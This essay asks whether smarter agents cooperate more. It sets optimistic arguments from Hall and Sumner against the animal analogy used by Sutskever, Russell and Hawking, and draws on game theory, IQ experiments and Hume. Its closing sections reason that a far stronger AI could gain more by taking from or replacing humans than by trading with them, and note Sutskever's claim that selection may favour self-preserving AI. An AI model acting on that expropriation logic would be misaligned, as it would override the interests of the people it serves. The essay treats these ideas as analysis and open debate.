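# Does greater intelligence make agents more cooperative? The argument from how humans treat animals

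## The claim that smarter agents cooperate more, and the reply from animals

Moral philosophers have long asked whether greater intelligence makes agents more cooperative, and the question now matters in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect machines more capable than humans to treat humans well, because they think smarter agents see more clearly how much they gain by working together. Critics reply that humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, cooperate with one another on an enormous scale yet clear forests, dam rivers and pave meadows with little regard for the animals that live there. They doubt that machines would be more considerate of humans than humans have been of other animals.

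A hypothetical town builds a hospital in a wet meadow on its outskirts because that is the best site, and runs a highway across the meadow so that ambulances can get through from the surrounding villages. Planners, surveyors, nurses and road crews work on the project for years and mostly keep their promises to one another. The hospital is meant to relieve suffering, and none of these people has anything against the frogs, voles and ground-nesting birds in the meadow. A few of them probably feed birds at home. The animals lose their home anyway, and the town faces no consequences for failing to consult them.

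*Intelligence* here means the ability to achieve one's goals across many kinds of situation, whatever the goals are. People who can drain a meadow and staff an operating theatre have a lot of it, and would have just as much if their goal had been to build a casino. *Cooperation* means acting so that both parties do better than if each had acted alone or against the other. The surveyors and the road crew cooperated, but the town and the voles did not, because the voles ended up worse off. *Moral concern* is caring about another being's interests for its own sake, not for what it gives in return. The builders cared a lot about future patients and a little about the birds, but not enough about the birds to move the road. *Power* is what one party can do to another or withhold from it, and the power gap is the difference between two parties' power. The town could remove the meadow, while the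 voles could neither stop the bulldozers nor withhold anything the town needed.

Intelligence, power, cooperation and moral concern can each occur without the others. Two firms whose owners despise each other can cooperate for decades by trading at a profit to both. A road crew that builds a tunnel under a highway for migrating toads shows moral concern, but it isn't cooperating with them, since the toads have nothing to give back. A brilliant prisoner has very little power. So when someone predicts that a smarter machine will be nicer, it matters whether they expect it to trade with people or to care about them.

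Even the word "smarter" is disputed. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagrees in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell observes that this would be little comfort to the chimpanzees, since they survive only because humans allow it. Both sides can use a rough definition, in which the smarter agent is the one that achieves its goals in far more kinds of situation.

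### The optimistic argument

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall sets out the optimistic view at length in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. In the long run, agents that deal honestly with one another do better than agents that lie, cheat and steal.
2. The smarter an agent is, the more likely it is to understand this and to act on it.
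3. So smarter agents are, in general, more cooperative.
4. AI will become smarter than humans.
5. So AI smarter than humans will cooperate with humans.

Hall's evidence that honesty pays comes from national wealth. He cites a 2006 World Bank survey that put wealth per head at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. Natural resources made up 26 percent of wealth in the poor countries but only 2 percent in the rich ones, where most wealth consisted of people's skills and institutions such as the rule of law. Wealth of that sort does not build up where people steal it. Hall connects honesty with intelligence by noting that human crime becomes rarer as IQ rises. He adds that career criminals also tend to be poor, and the correlation alone cannot separate the effect of IQ from that of poverty.

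Hall's broadest evidence is historical. Forty thousand years ago people lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war, and now they live in near peace in societies that span a continent. Their genes have hardly changed. Hall concludes that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". "Smarter" here has to mean having more good ideas, since the brains are the same. That is a fair use of the word, but the history then shows what one kind of mind did with more knowledge, not how duller minds compare with brighter ones.

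The chapter gives many other reasons for hope. Engineers could build AIs that are nice from the start, without the selfishness that human infants have to unlearn. AIs could copy experience directly from one another and so inherit the lessons that morality sums up. They need not have the human instinct for rank, which lets an authority figure override a person's conscience. With no fixed lifespan, they would have a long time to benefit from a good reputation or suffer from a bad one. They could read all of moral philosophy and game theory, keep track of far more partners than a person can, and perhaps open their own code to inspection to guarantee good behaviour. Hall also thinks some of these traits would last as AIs rewrote themselves, because a system that understands economics is unlikely to consider forgetting it an improvement.

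Few of the items on Hall's list result from intelligence. A careful designer could include or leave out most of them. A brilliant AI with a built-in taste for dominance would lack the benefit despite its intelligence. The list therefore gives more support to the claim that people *could* build machines better than themselves than to the claim that intelligence will make machines better. Hall partly concedes this, since he expects corporations and armies to build plenty of selfish and aggressive AIs.

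Hall makes a more damaging concession under the heading of bad news. Differences in ability among AIs could be much greater than those among humans, and this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism", that is, the pressure to return favours. Honest dealing benefits an agent when its partner has something to offer or can hit back. Hall is discussing AIs of unequal strength, but the same reasoning applies to AIs and people, so it bears directly on the step from "smarter agents are more cooperative" to "AI will cooperate with humans". His answer for the human case is comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. He also allows that humans could turn out to be the least honest of all thinking creatures, and that AIs could refuse to deal with them.

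The economist Scott Sumner has a similar hope, but his argument relies on moral concern where Hall's relies on long-run self-interest. In 2025, at a gathering of bloggers called LessOnline, he debated Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI built with present methods to be lethal. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, discussed Sumner's remarks that June in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* By his account, Sumner thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this will continue once AIs are smarter than humans. On this argument, greater intelligence widens empathy, which leads to better treatment of others, so a very intelligent AI should treat humans well even if they have nothing to sell.

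Sumner gave a fuller defence at the same gathering, in an interview for Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), and McCluskey answered it in *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025). As McCluskey reads him, Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty in holding that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history, not as facts that any intelligent mind could discover. Sumner still thinks an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. For example, he thinks an AI that Nazis built and failed to align would feel more empathy for Jews than one that had absorbed Nazi values. McCluskey finds this partly right, but suspects that it depends on the Nazi moral system containing contradictions that a wiser mind could resolve.

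McCluskey also uses psychopaths to test the link between intelligence and empathy. Sumner's position implies that psychopaths cannot empathise because their cognition lacks something. As McCluskey understands it, experts think psychopaths can empathise, but usually do so only when it serves their goals or someone prompts them. He got this summary from an AI search engine, which is weak evidence. If the summary is right, being able to understand what others feel does not by itself make someone want to act on it.

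The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He argues that anyone who accepts it in practice can no longer see education and enlightenment as ways to improve people morally. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* takes this remark as its starting point.

### The animal argument

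The reply from animals also has a simple structure.

1. Humans are far smarter than other animals.
2. Humans cooperate closely with one another.
3. Humans nevertheless override the interests of animals that stand in the way of human goals, usually without ill will.
4. So neither intelligence nor cooperation among the intelligent ensures cooperation with the less capable.

Some who use the argument stop there. Others carry it on to a prediction.

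5. AI smarter than humans would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to animals.
6. So such an AI would, by default, override human interests.

The highway example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was its chief scientist when The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023), a short film of interviews with him, came out. The film-maker, Tonje Hessen Schei, talked with him between 2016 and 2019, according to a description reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation. Sutskever discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans at nearly all mental tasks. He does not expect AGIs to hate people. He points out that people are fond of animals, but when people need a highway between two cities, they build it without asking the animals' permission because the road is important to them. He thinks that AGIs that are truly autonomous and act on their own behalf will, by default,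 treat people the same way.

In Sutskever's example, humans have moral concern for animals, and even affection, but build the road anyway. To answer him, an optimist would have to show more than that intelligence brings *some* concern for weaker beings. In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he suggested that an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone. He offered human empathy for animals, though limited, as a sign that such concern can arise without anyone planning it. One blogger, encouraged by Sutskever's remarks, wrote in *We are nowhere near AGI. That's bad*, "The smarter it gets, the more empathic it will get." The post ends by suggesting that animals may have more to hope for from the moral progress of AI than from that of humans.

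Russell's preferred example is the gorilla. His "gorilla problem", as The Next Web puts the question from his book, is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with much greater intelligence. He was still using the comparison in December 2025, on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). According to the summary of that interview in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, the human line split from the gorilla line a few million years ago, and gorillas now have no say in whether they continue to exist because humans are smarter. This is a point about power. Many humans work hard to protect gorillas, but the gorillas still depend on a decision in which they have no part. Russell's version of the argument would therefore still apply to an AI that treated people kindly.

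The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants as his example in October 2015, when a teacher on Reddit asked him what to tell students about the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* reprints his reply, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks, would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and humans would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He then asked the reader to imagine running a green hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded, and concluded "too bad for the ants," as quoted in CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015).

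The dam, like the hospital, is meant to do good, and nobody working on it hates the ants. Hawking wanted to correct the idea, which he thought the media had taken from films, that AI is dangerous because it might turn evil. His conclusion also depends on whether the AI's goals match those of humans.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared humans to an even simpler form of life, bacteria. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay on Russell's book, highlights a sentence in which he imagined cyberspace full of superminds whose affairs are as far beyond human concerns as human affairs are beyond those of bacteria. The choice of organism matters because people know that gorillas suffer and have laws to protect them, but few people think about ants for long, and almost nobody wonders what is good for a bacterium. Someone who compares humans to ants therefore assumes a wider gap between us and smarter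 agents, and less sympathy from them, than someone who compares us to gorillas.

### Cooperation with whom

In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, McCluskey splits Sumner's optimism into two claims. The first is that cooperative entities, with an ethical system at least as advanced as the human one, will dominate the world. The second is that humans will be among the entities they cooperate with. McCluskey gives the first claim a probability of more than 90 percent and thinks economists such as Sumner are right to stress it. He is much less sure of the second and gives no figure for it.

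The division shows that the optimists' best evidence can, on its own, raise the overall chance of a good outcome only slightly. Suppose the chance that cooperative entities come to dominate is 0.9, and the chance that they then include humans is 0.3 (an invented number). The chance of both is 0.27. Certainty that the dominant entities will cooperate among themselves would raise it only to 0.30. Nearly all the doubt is about whether humans are included, and much of Hall's list has no bearing on that. AIs that keep track of many partners and can prove their honesty to one another would form an excellent society among themselves, as the hospital town did, but that doesn't show they would include humans.

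McCluskey has several reasons to doubt that the moral circle, the set of beings to whom an agent or society extends moral concern, will widen on its own. People commonly describe its history as one of expansion, but they judge this by their current standards, so a passing fashion would look as much like progress as a lasting discovery would. Growth in cooperation can be measured more firmly, for example by economic output and life expectancy. He also notes that adults have restricted children's freedom to wander during his lifetime, much as zookeepers put safety ahead of happiness, and he finds it easy to imagine an AI treating adult humans the same way.

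He suggests looking at cats and chickens to see how very unequal minds relate. His impression is that rising human intelligence has not made people treat them more ethically, while rising wealth has helped a little. People know the moral case against factory farming but respond mainly to the price of chicken. *Further thoughts on AI ethics* adds that people protect some animals partly to show other people that they are cooperative. Dogs, unlike octopuses, are good for this because they display gratitude and other people notice how they are treated. He sees no obvious reason for superintelligences to send one another such signals by being good to humans. These are a blogger's impressions, and he presents them as such, but they describe how a species could become richer, better informed and more cooperative while its treatment of other animals still depended mostly on cost.

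### Counterexample and forecast

People use the animal case in two ways, which need very different amounts of support. The first is as a counterexample to the generalisation that intelligence always brings cooperation with the less capable. One real exception is enough to refute that, and the meadow is one, whatever is true of AI. The orthogonality thesis is similarly modest. As LessWrong's article on it explains, the thesis is that at least one possible agent of a given kind exists, not that every agent people might build is of that kind. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can still agree on this much. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps in the case for dangerous AI he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

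Careful optimists do not defend the generalisation that the critics attack. Hall gives AIs "a very good chance" of being better moral creatures than humans. Sumner, by McCluskey's account, is mainly arguing against people who are almost certain of doom. Both describe a tendency, which can hold despite exceptions, just as smoking causes cancer even though some smokers are healthy at ninety. To answer Hall or Sumner, a critic has to defend a forecast that AI will probably follow the pattern of how humans treat animals.

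For the analogy to support a forecast about AI, at least four more things must be true. First, the way humans treat animals must be typical of how intelligent agents treat much weaker ones, and humans are the only example so far. Second, AIs must have goals that conflict with human interests. Third, they must be powerful enough, and independent enough of human labour and goodwill, to pursue those goals anyway. Fourth, it must not change the outcome that people design and train AIs, when animals had no part in designing humans. Sutskever comes closest to making such a forecast, but he limits it to truly autonomous AGIs. He also argues, without relying on the analogy, that if developers fail to program the first AGIs' aims correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first.

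Optimists also need to justify their extrapolation. They base their expectation on how humans came to treat one another, and a steady trend among humans is no better a guide to a new kind of mind than how humans treat animals. McCluskey draws a moderate conclusion from this. He thinks uncertainty about how moral circles will change is probably enough to keep a sensible person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe below 90 percent. He argues that lowering it to 50 percent or less requires examining the goals that AIs are likely to be trained to follow.

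## Why intelligence helps equals cooperate

Hall's argument starts from the premise that honest agents do better than cheats in the long run. Game theorists, who study choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, can say fairly precisely when this is true. They usually model it with the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the dilemma's name and the story of two arrested accomplices.

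### One round and many rounds

Suppose two firms whose owners despise each other swap sealed crates of machine parts. Each firm can cooperate by packing sound parts or defect by packing scrap. The table gives a firm's profit for each combination of choices.

| | Other firm sends sound parts | Other firm sends scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sends sound parts | 3 | 0 |
| Firm sends scrap | 5 | 1 |

If the firms trade only once, each owner earns more by sending scrap, whatever the other sends. If the other crate holds sound parts, sending scrap earns 5 instead of 3. If it holds scrap, sending scrap earns 1 instead of 0. Both owners therefore send scrap and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by sending sound parts. Greater intelligence doesn't help here, because a brilliant owner who cares only about profit will reach the same conclusion.

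Now suppose that the firms swap crates every month, and that after each swap there is a probability *p* that they will trade again. Both follow a policy that game theorists call grim trigger: send sound parts until the other firm sends scrap, and after that send scrap for ever. A firm that stays honest makes 3 in every month that the trade lasts, so its expected total is

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

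A firm that cheats in the first month makes 5, and then only 1 in each later month, because the other firm never sends it sound parts again. Its expected total is

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is the cheat's one-month gain (5 − 3) divided by the drop from its profit that month to its monthly profit under punishment (5 − 1). The honest firm expects to earn 12 in total and the cheat 8 if the chance of another month is 75 percent, but 4 and about 5.3 if the chance is 25 percent.

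Game theorists call *p* the shadow of the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people have used it to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why diners tip better at their local restaurant.

The result depends on the owners not knowing which exchange will be the last. If both know that the twelfth crate is the last, nobody can punish cheating on it, so both will cheat. Nothing they do in the eleventh month can change that, so they will cheat in the eleventh as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Perfect reasoners who know that they are dealing with perfect reasoners would therefore never cooperate when the end is known. Real people mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds, and earn more as a result.

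The other limit is that a high *p* makes cooperation possible but not certain. If one firm always sends scrap, the other can do no better than to send scrap too, however long they expect to trade. Mutual cheating and mutual honesty are both stable, as are mixtures of the two, so two rational owners could get stuck in any of them. Intelligence therefore helps only if it helps people reach mutual honesty and stay there.

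### Axelrod's tournaments

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out which policies do well against many different opponents. He invited people to submit computer programs for playing the repeated dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and had every program play every other. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, scored highest of the 14 entries. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries. Tit for tat won again, even though entrants knew it had won the first. He attributed its success mainly to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and its behavior is easy for opponents to recognize.

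The tournaments gave optimists examples of cooperation succeeding, which the calculation about the two firms could not. Cooperative programs finished at the top of a field that contained plenty of cheats, even though the programs had no shared plan and no authority to enforce promises. The conditions favoured cooperation, though. Axelrod set the chance of a game ending after any given move at about a third of one percent, so *p* was above 0.99, when 0.5 would have been enough. Tit for tat is also about as unintelligent as a program can be, since it does little more than copy the other player's last move.

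In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving code running again and replayed the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the replays, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31 percent. Borufsen's program is a more elaborate variant of tit for tat that can end a cycle of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. Programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves, an unusually high rate, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat.

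Knight and colleagues then put the old entries into a field of 272 strategies. Computers had trained eleven of the top sixteen by trial and error. The best of the old entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The winner cooperated in 76 percent of its moves, compared with an average of 63 percent across the field, which fits the optimistic view that better players cooperate more. But the leading strategies cooperated much more with one another than with lower-ranked opponents, and they appear to have succeeded partly by exploiting those opponents. The losers had the same moves and payoffs as the winners, so they were easier to exploit only because they responded badly.

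Mistakes also change the outcome. When Knight and colleagues gave each program's move a 1 percent chance of flipping by accident, cooperation in the original field fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit for tat lost its lead. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players can spend a long time punishing each other in turn. So a player has to carry out a good policy reliably as well as adopt it, and people differ in how well they do that.

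### Players sorted by a reasoning test

To gain from a long relationship, a person has to foresee that if they cheat today, they will lose the other person's cooperation tomorrow. They then have to resist the larger immediate payoff from cheating in every round. Intelligence seems likely to help with both. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested this on students at the University of Warwick in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, with 792 participants across all their experiments.

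The students first took a Raven test, a common measure of general reasoning that asks people to complete visual patterns. Two days later they came back to play games for money. In the main experiment, the researchers put higher scorers in one group and lower scorers in another, without telling the students how the groups were formed. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, partners earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the partner 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended everyone moved on to someone new. By the formula for the two firms, the threshold here is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. The 0.75 chance of another round was well above that, so the threat of permanent punishment was strong enough to support cooperation.

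The two groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the higher group's rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the lower group's slipped to about 40 percent and stayed there. In a questionnaire afterwards, members of both groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The brighter students kept cooperating because they learned during the session that it benefited them, not because they had arrived with kinder intentions.

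Proto and colleagues attribute most of the gap to errors in carrying out a plan. They count it as an error when a player defects straight after a round in which both players cooperated, because none of the strategies they identified in the data makes that profitable. Students with lower scores did it more often. Proto and colleagues compare this with "goal neglect", which psychologists had found in simpler tasks, where people can state a rule and still forget to apply it. Defecting brings 2 extra points at once but risks a loss of 23 points in each round of punishment that follows. A player who briefly forgets the plan takes the 2 points, the partner retaliates, and the pair may never return to cooperating. Small differences in how often this happened led to a large difference between the groups.

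Higher scorers also retaliated against defection at least as firmly as lower scorers did. The economists think this made them better teachers, since their partners soon learned that they gained nothing by defecting. If higher scorers had forgiven every defection, their partners would have learned that defecting worked.

A comparison with the stag hunt supports the explanation. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the experiment, a shared stag was worth 48 points to each player, a hare 25, and a failed attempt at a stag nothing. Once two players are hunting stags together, neither can gain by switching, even for a single round. Both groups soon settled on stags and stayed with them. If intelligence made people more cooperative in general, it should have made some difference here too, as it did where a quick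 gain conflicted with a larger one later.

Personality mattered less than might be expected. When the researchers sorted students by agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the advantage had mostly gone by the end. Groups high in conscientiousness cooperated less than groups low in it, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperating with a stranger is a risk. *Why societies cooperate* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2018) concludes that intelligence is the primary condition for a cohesive, cooperative society. That is a broad conclusion to draw from students playing for about £20 each, though it is very close to what Hall believes.

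Their own results from games with fewer expected rounds suggest a narrower conclusion. When they cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation rose in only one of the four higher-scoring sessions. In the others it stagnated or fell, much as it did among lower scorers. Permanent punishment would still have made defecting unprofitable, since 0.5 is far above the required minimum of 0.08. But a player who opens by cooperating also risks meeting someone who always defects, and has less time to make up the loss. If every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects, then with a 75 percent chance of another round, conditional cooperation beats constant defection when at least 16 percent of partners are conditional cooperators. With a 50 percent chance, at least 38 percent must be. Proto and colleagues conclude that their brighter subjects are "not unconditional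 cooperators".

### Bright and less bright players together

Groups sorted by test score are rare outside laboratories, and the optimistic argument is about how smarter agents treat less smart ones. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) ran the same dilemma with 214 people in Heidelberg, some in sorted groups and others in mixed ones. The lower scorers had IQs of roughly 76 to 106, and the higher scorers roughly 102 to 127.

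The results mostly support the optimist. Average cooperation and earnings were higher in mixed groups than in sorted ones, because the lower scorers learned to cooperate from the higher scorers. Over the first 20 games, groups of lower scorers cooperated about 22 percent less than mixed groups did, and groups of higher scorers about 10 percent more. After that, the higher scorers no longer had an advantage from playing only with each other. In the mixed sessions at Warwick, the earnings of the two kinds of player converged towards the end, which seems to rule out steady exploitation of the lower scorers by the higher scorers.

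After a partner defected, higher scorers were less likely to return to cooperating in mixed groups than in groups of other high scorers. Proto and colleagues use a model to show that this is expected when partners make more mistakes, because lenient strategies do worse as errors become more common in the population. The higher scorers were responding sensibly to unreliable partners, and the lower scorers were punished for longer after some of their mistakes.

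None of these players knew how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) gave players this information in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. It reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew them to be of lower ability. In a second game, the players did best by coordinating, but each preferred a different way of doing it. When the payoffs from the two ways differed only a little, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination broke down. When the difference was larger, they gave way. So knowing that the other party is less able can weaken cooperation even between people with identical moves and payoffs, and an AI much smarter than humans would presumably know that humans are less able.

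### Giving and voting in Sweden

Laboratory games are short and involve small sums. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) looked for the same link in the behavior of 1.2 million Swedes outside the laboratory. Military service was compulsory for Swedish men, and more than 90 percent of those born between 1951 and 1979 took a cognitive ability test at 18 or 19. The economists matched the scores to official records of charitable gifts between 2012 and 2015, turnout in the 2009 European Parliament election, and car ownership.

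Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that each one-standard-deviation increase in test score, about 15 IQ points, was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of giving to charity, a 31 percent higher likelihood of voting, and a 14 percent higher likelihood of owning an environmentally friendly car. These are relative increases, so the 40 percent for charity means about 7 percentage points on a base of roughly 17 percent. Men in the top score category were more than five times as likely to have given to charity as men in the bottom one.

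Clever people often have clever, prosperous parents, who may also teach their children to give and to vote. To account for this, Elinder and Erixson compared twins within 5,890 pairs of brothers, who had shared a womb, a home and usually a school. The links with intelligence were weaker within pairs, so much of the raw correlation came from background, especially for voting. But the brother who scored one standard deviation higher was still 26 percent more likely to give and 11 percent more likely to vote, and adjusting for income, education and family situation changed these estimates only slightly. Something connected with intelligence itself seems to account for the remaining correlation. However, twins can still differ in other ways, including their genes if they are not identical, so the comparison does not prove that intelligence is the cause.

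Self-interest also explains these behaviours less easily than it explains cooperation in a repeated game. A donor seldom meets the people who benefit, and one vote almost never decides an election. Still, two of the explanations that the economists take from earlier work refer to the giver's own advantage. One is that intelligent people can more easily earn back what they give away, and the other is that they may better understand how generosity brings favours in return. However, among 581 of the men who answered a survey, higher scorers also described themselves as more altruistic, though the link was modest.

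The tax records cover gifts to charities that help the economically needy or promote scientific research, so they would mostly exclude gifts made to help animals. The study is good evidence that brighter Swedes do more for other people, but it doesn't show how far their generosity extends beyond people.

### Whether thinking makes people more selfish

If intelligence helps people cooperate by helping them see their long-run interest, it could make them less cooperative when they interact only once. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, someone who thinks carefully about their own profit would conclude that they should defect, while someone who doesn't stop to think might cooperate out of habit.

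The psychologist David Rand defended an idea of this kind, the social heuristics hypothesis. People mostly deal with others they will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits them and becomes a habit. Someone with time to think may notice that a one-off laboratory game is different, and keep the money. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters had pushed people towards intuition, for example by making them decide quickly, or towards reflection. When cooperating could not benefit the cooperator, people in the intuitive conditions cooperated 17.3 percent more than those in the reflective conditions. When it could, Rand found no significant difference.

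A later meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants found an overall effect of 2.2 percentage points, about a third of the size of Rand's. Without six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion over reason, the effect shrank to 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. Telling people to follow their feelings is different from making them think less, because the instruction may itself suggest generosity. Rand's main estimate also leaves out participants who ignored the instructions, such as those who took too long to answer, while the later analysis keeps them because people who manage to decide in a few seconds may differ from the rest in other ways.

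The later analysis is more convincing because it is larger, includes big preregistered replications, and traces the disagreement to one small group of experiments. It gives little support to the fear that reflection makes decent people selfish and calculating, and none to the hope that it makes people kinder in one-off encounters. Thinking for ten extra seconds is also a poor proxy for greater intelligence.

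Studies that measure intelligence directly, in games where one person divides money or pays into a common pot, have produced mixed results. Elinder and Erixson list four in which more intelligent people gave less, three in which they gave more and two that found no link. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment in which one player sends money to another, who can choose to send some back. People with higher IQs sent more at the start, although a selfish player should send nothing. As second movers, they returned more than others did to generous partners and less to stingy ones. This is close to tit for tat, even though the game had only one round.

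### Equal partners

In all the games, each party could hurt the other. A Warwick student with a modest Raven score could cut a brilliant partner's earnings from 48 points to 12 by pressing a key, so the partner had good reason to keep that student content. The Swedish donors are a partial exception because the people they helped could do little for them in return, but donors and recipients were all human, and most lived under laws that protect both. The two firms could also hurt each other, and honesty was more profitable because a cheated firm could send scrap in reply. If one firm could neither retaliate nor stop trading, the other could make 5 every month by cheating it, and honesty would not be the better policy for any value of *p*, however close to 1.

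## When one side is far stronger

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment as a matter of humanity, but not justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises. The creatures would keep their possessions only with human permission, and would have to hand over anything a human wanted.

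This follows from his view of why justice exists. He argued that people respect one another's property because everyone gains from the rule, and that such rules lapse when they stop being useful. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would bother to say what belonged to whom, and after a shipwreck nobody blames a survivor for seizing whatever will keep him alive. Someone who can rob a neighbour with no risk of trouble gains nothing from a rule against robbery, so no such rule would develop between humans and the helpless species.

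Hume's two kinds of restraint, justice and humanity, correspond closely to cooperation and moral concern. Justice, he argues, grows out of self-interest among parties who can help or hurt one another. By humanity he means compassion, which is the only thing that would protect the weaker species.

Hume added that humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals. Europeans, he wrote, had imagined themselves so far above American Indians that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them. So compassion failed too, even within a single species. Men in many nations denied women all property and had the combined force to keep doing so, but he thought women could commonly break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. His view of women is dated, but the example shows that a physically weaker party has some power if it can give the stronger one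 something that force cannot easily get.

*Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, stresses that the imagined creatures are rational. It describes them as able to obey, surrender their possessions and resent their inferior status, but says they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them. They are therefore a better analogy than frogs or voles for humans living under a superintelligence. Those humans would understand its demands, but on Hume's account this would not protect them.

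### How much punishment is enough

Hume's creatures cannot retaliate, but the two firms that swap crates could. For those firms, honesty paid once the chance of another month reached 0.5, because retaliation cut a cheat's monthly profit from 5 to 1, below the 3 that honest trade brought. If a weaker firm's retaliation cuts the cheat's later profit only to 2, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the cheat can still make 3 a month under punishment, the threshold is 1, and no real relationship is certain to continue. If the cheat can make more than 3, cheating pays however long the firms expect to trade.

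So the weaker party has to be able to push the stronger one's profit below what honest dealing would bring, but it doesn't have to be able to win a fight. Two very unequal parties can meet this condition.

Someone other than the victim can also punish wrongdoing. In the talk *Ethics for Machines*, Hall argued that the larger the number of intelligent minds around an AI, the more likely others are to discover and punish anything underhand it does, so an AI that plans far ahead would be honest. This is plausible for an AI that cheats other AIs. For it to protect humans, the other AIs would have to care enough about humans to retaliate on their behalf. The police can punish a man who robs a small child even though the child can't, but there was nobody to punish the town that drained the meadow.

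### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

Hall's other answer for humans was comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo's work of 1817. In Hall's example, you can make 8 widgets or 4 doohickeys an hour, while Joe can make only 1 of either. You are better at both, but a doohickey takes you as long as 2 widgets, while it takes Joe only as long as 1. Suppose Joe spends an eight-hour day making 8 doohickeys and you give him 12 widgets for them. Making the widgets takes you an hour and a half, while making the doohickeys would have taken two hours, so you save half an hour a day, enough to make 4 more widgets. Joe gets 12 widgets, when he could have made only 8.

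The reasoning is correct, but Hall only compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone, and a much stronger party has other choices. You could take Joe's doohickeys without paying. If you were a computer program, you could also put a copy of yourself on Joe's land, where it would make 64 widgets in an eight-hour day.

| What you do about Joe | Your daily gain, in widgets |
|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 |
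| Trade 12 widgets for his 8 doohickeys | 4 |
| Take his 8 doohickeys without payment | 16, less the cost of feeding and guarding him |
| Replace him with a copy of yourself | 64, less the cost of running the copy |

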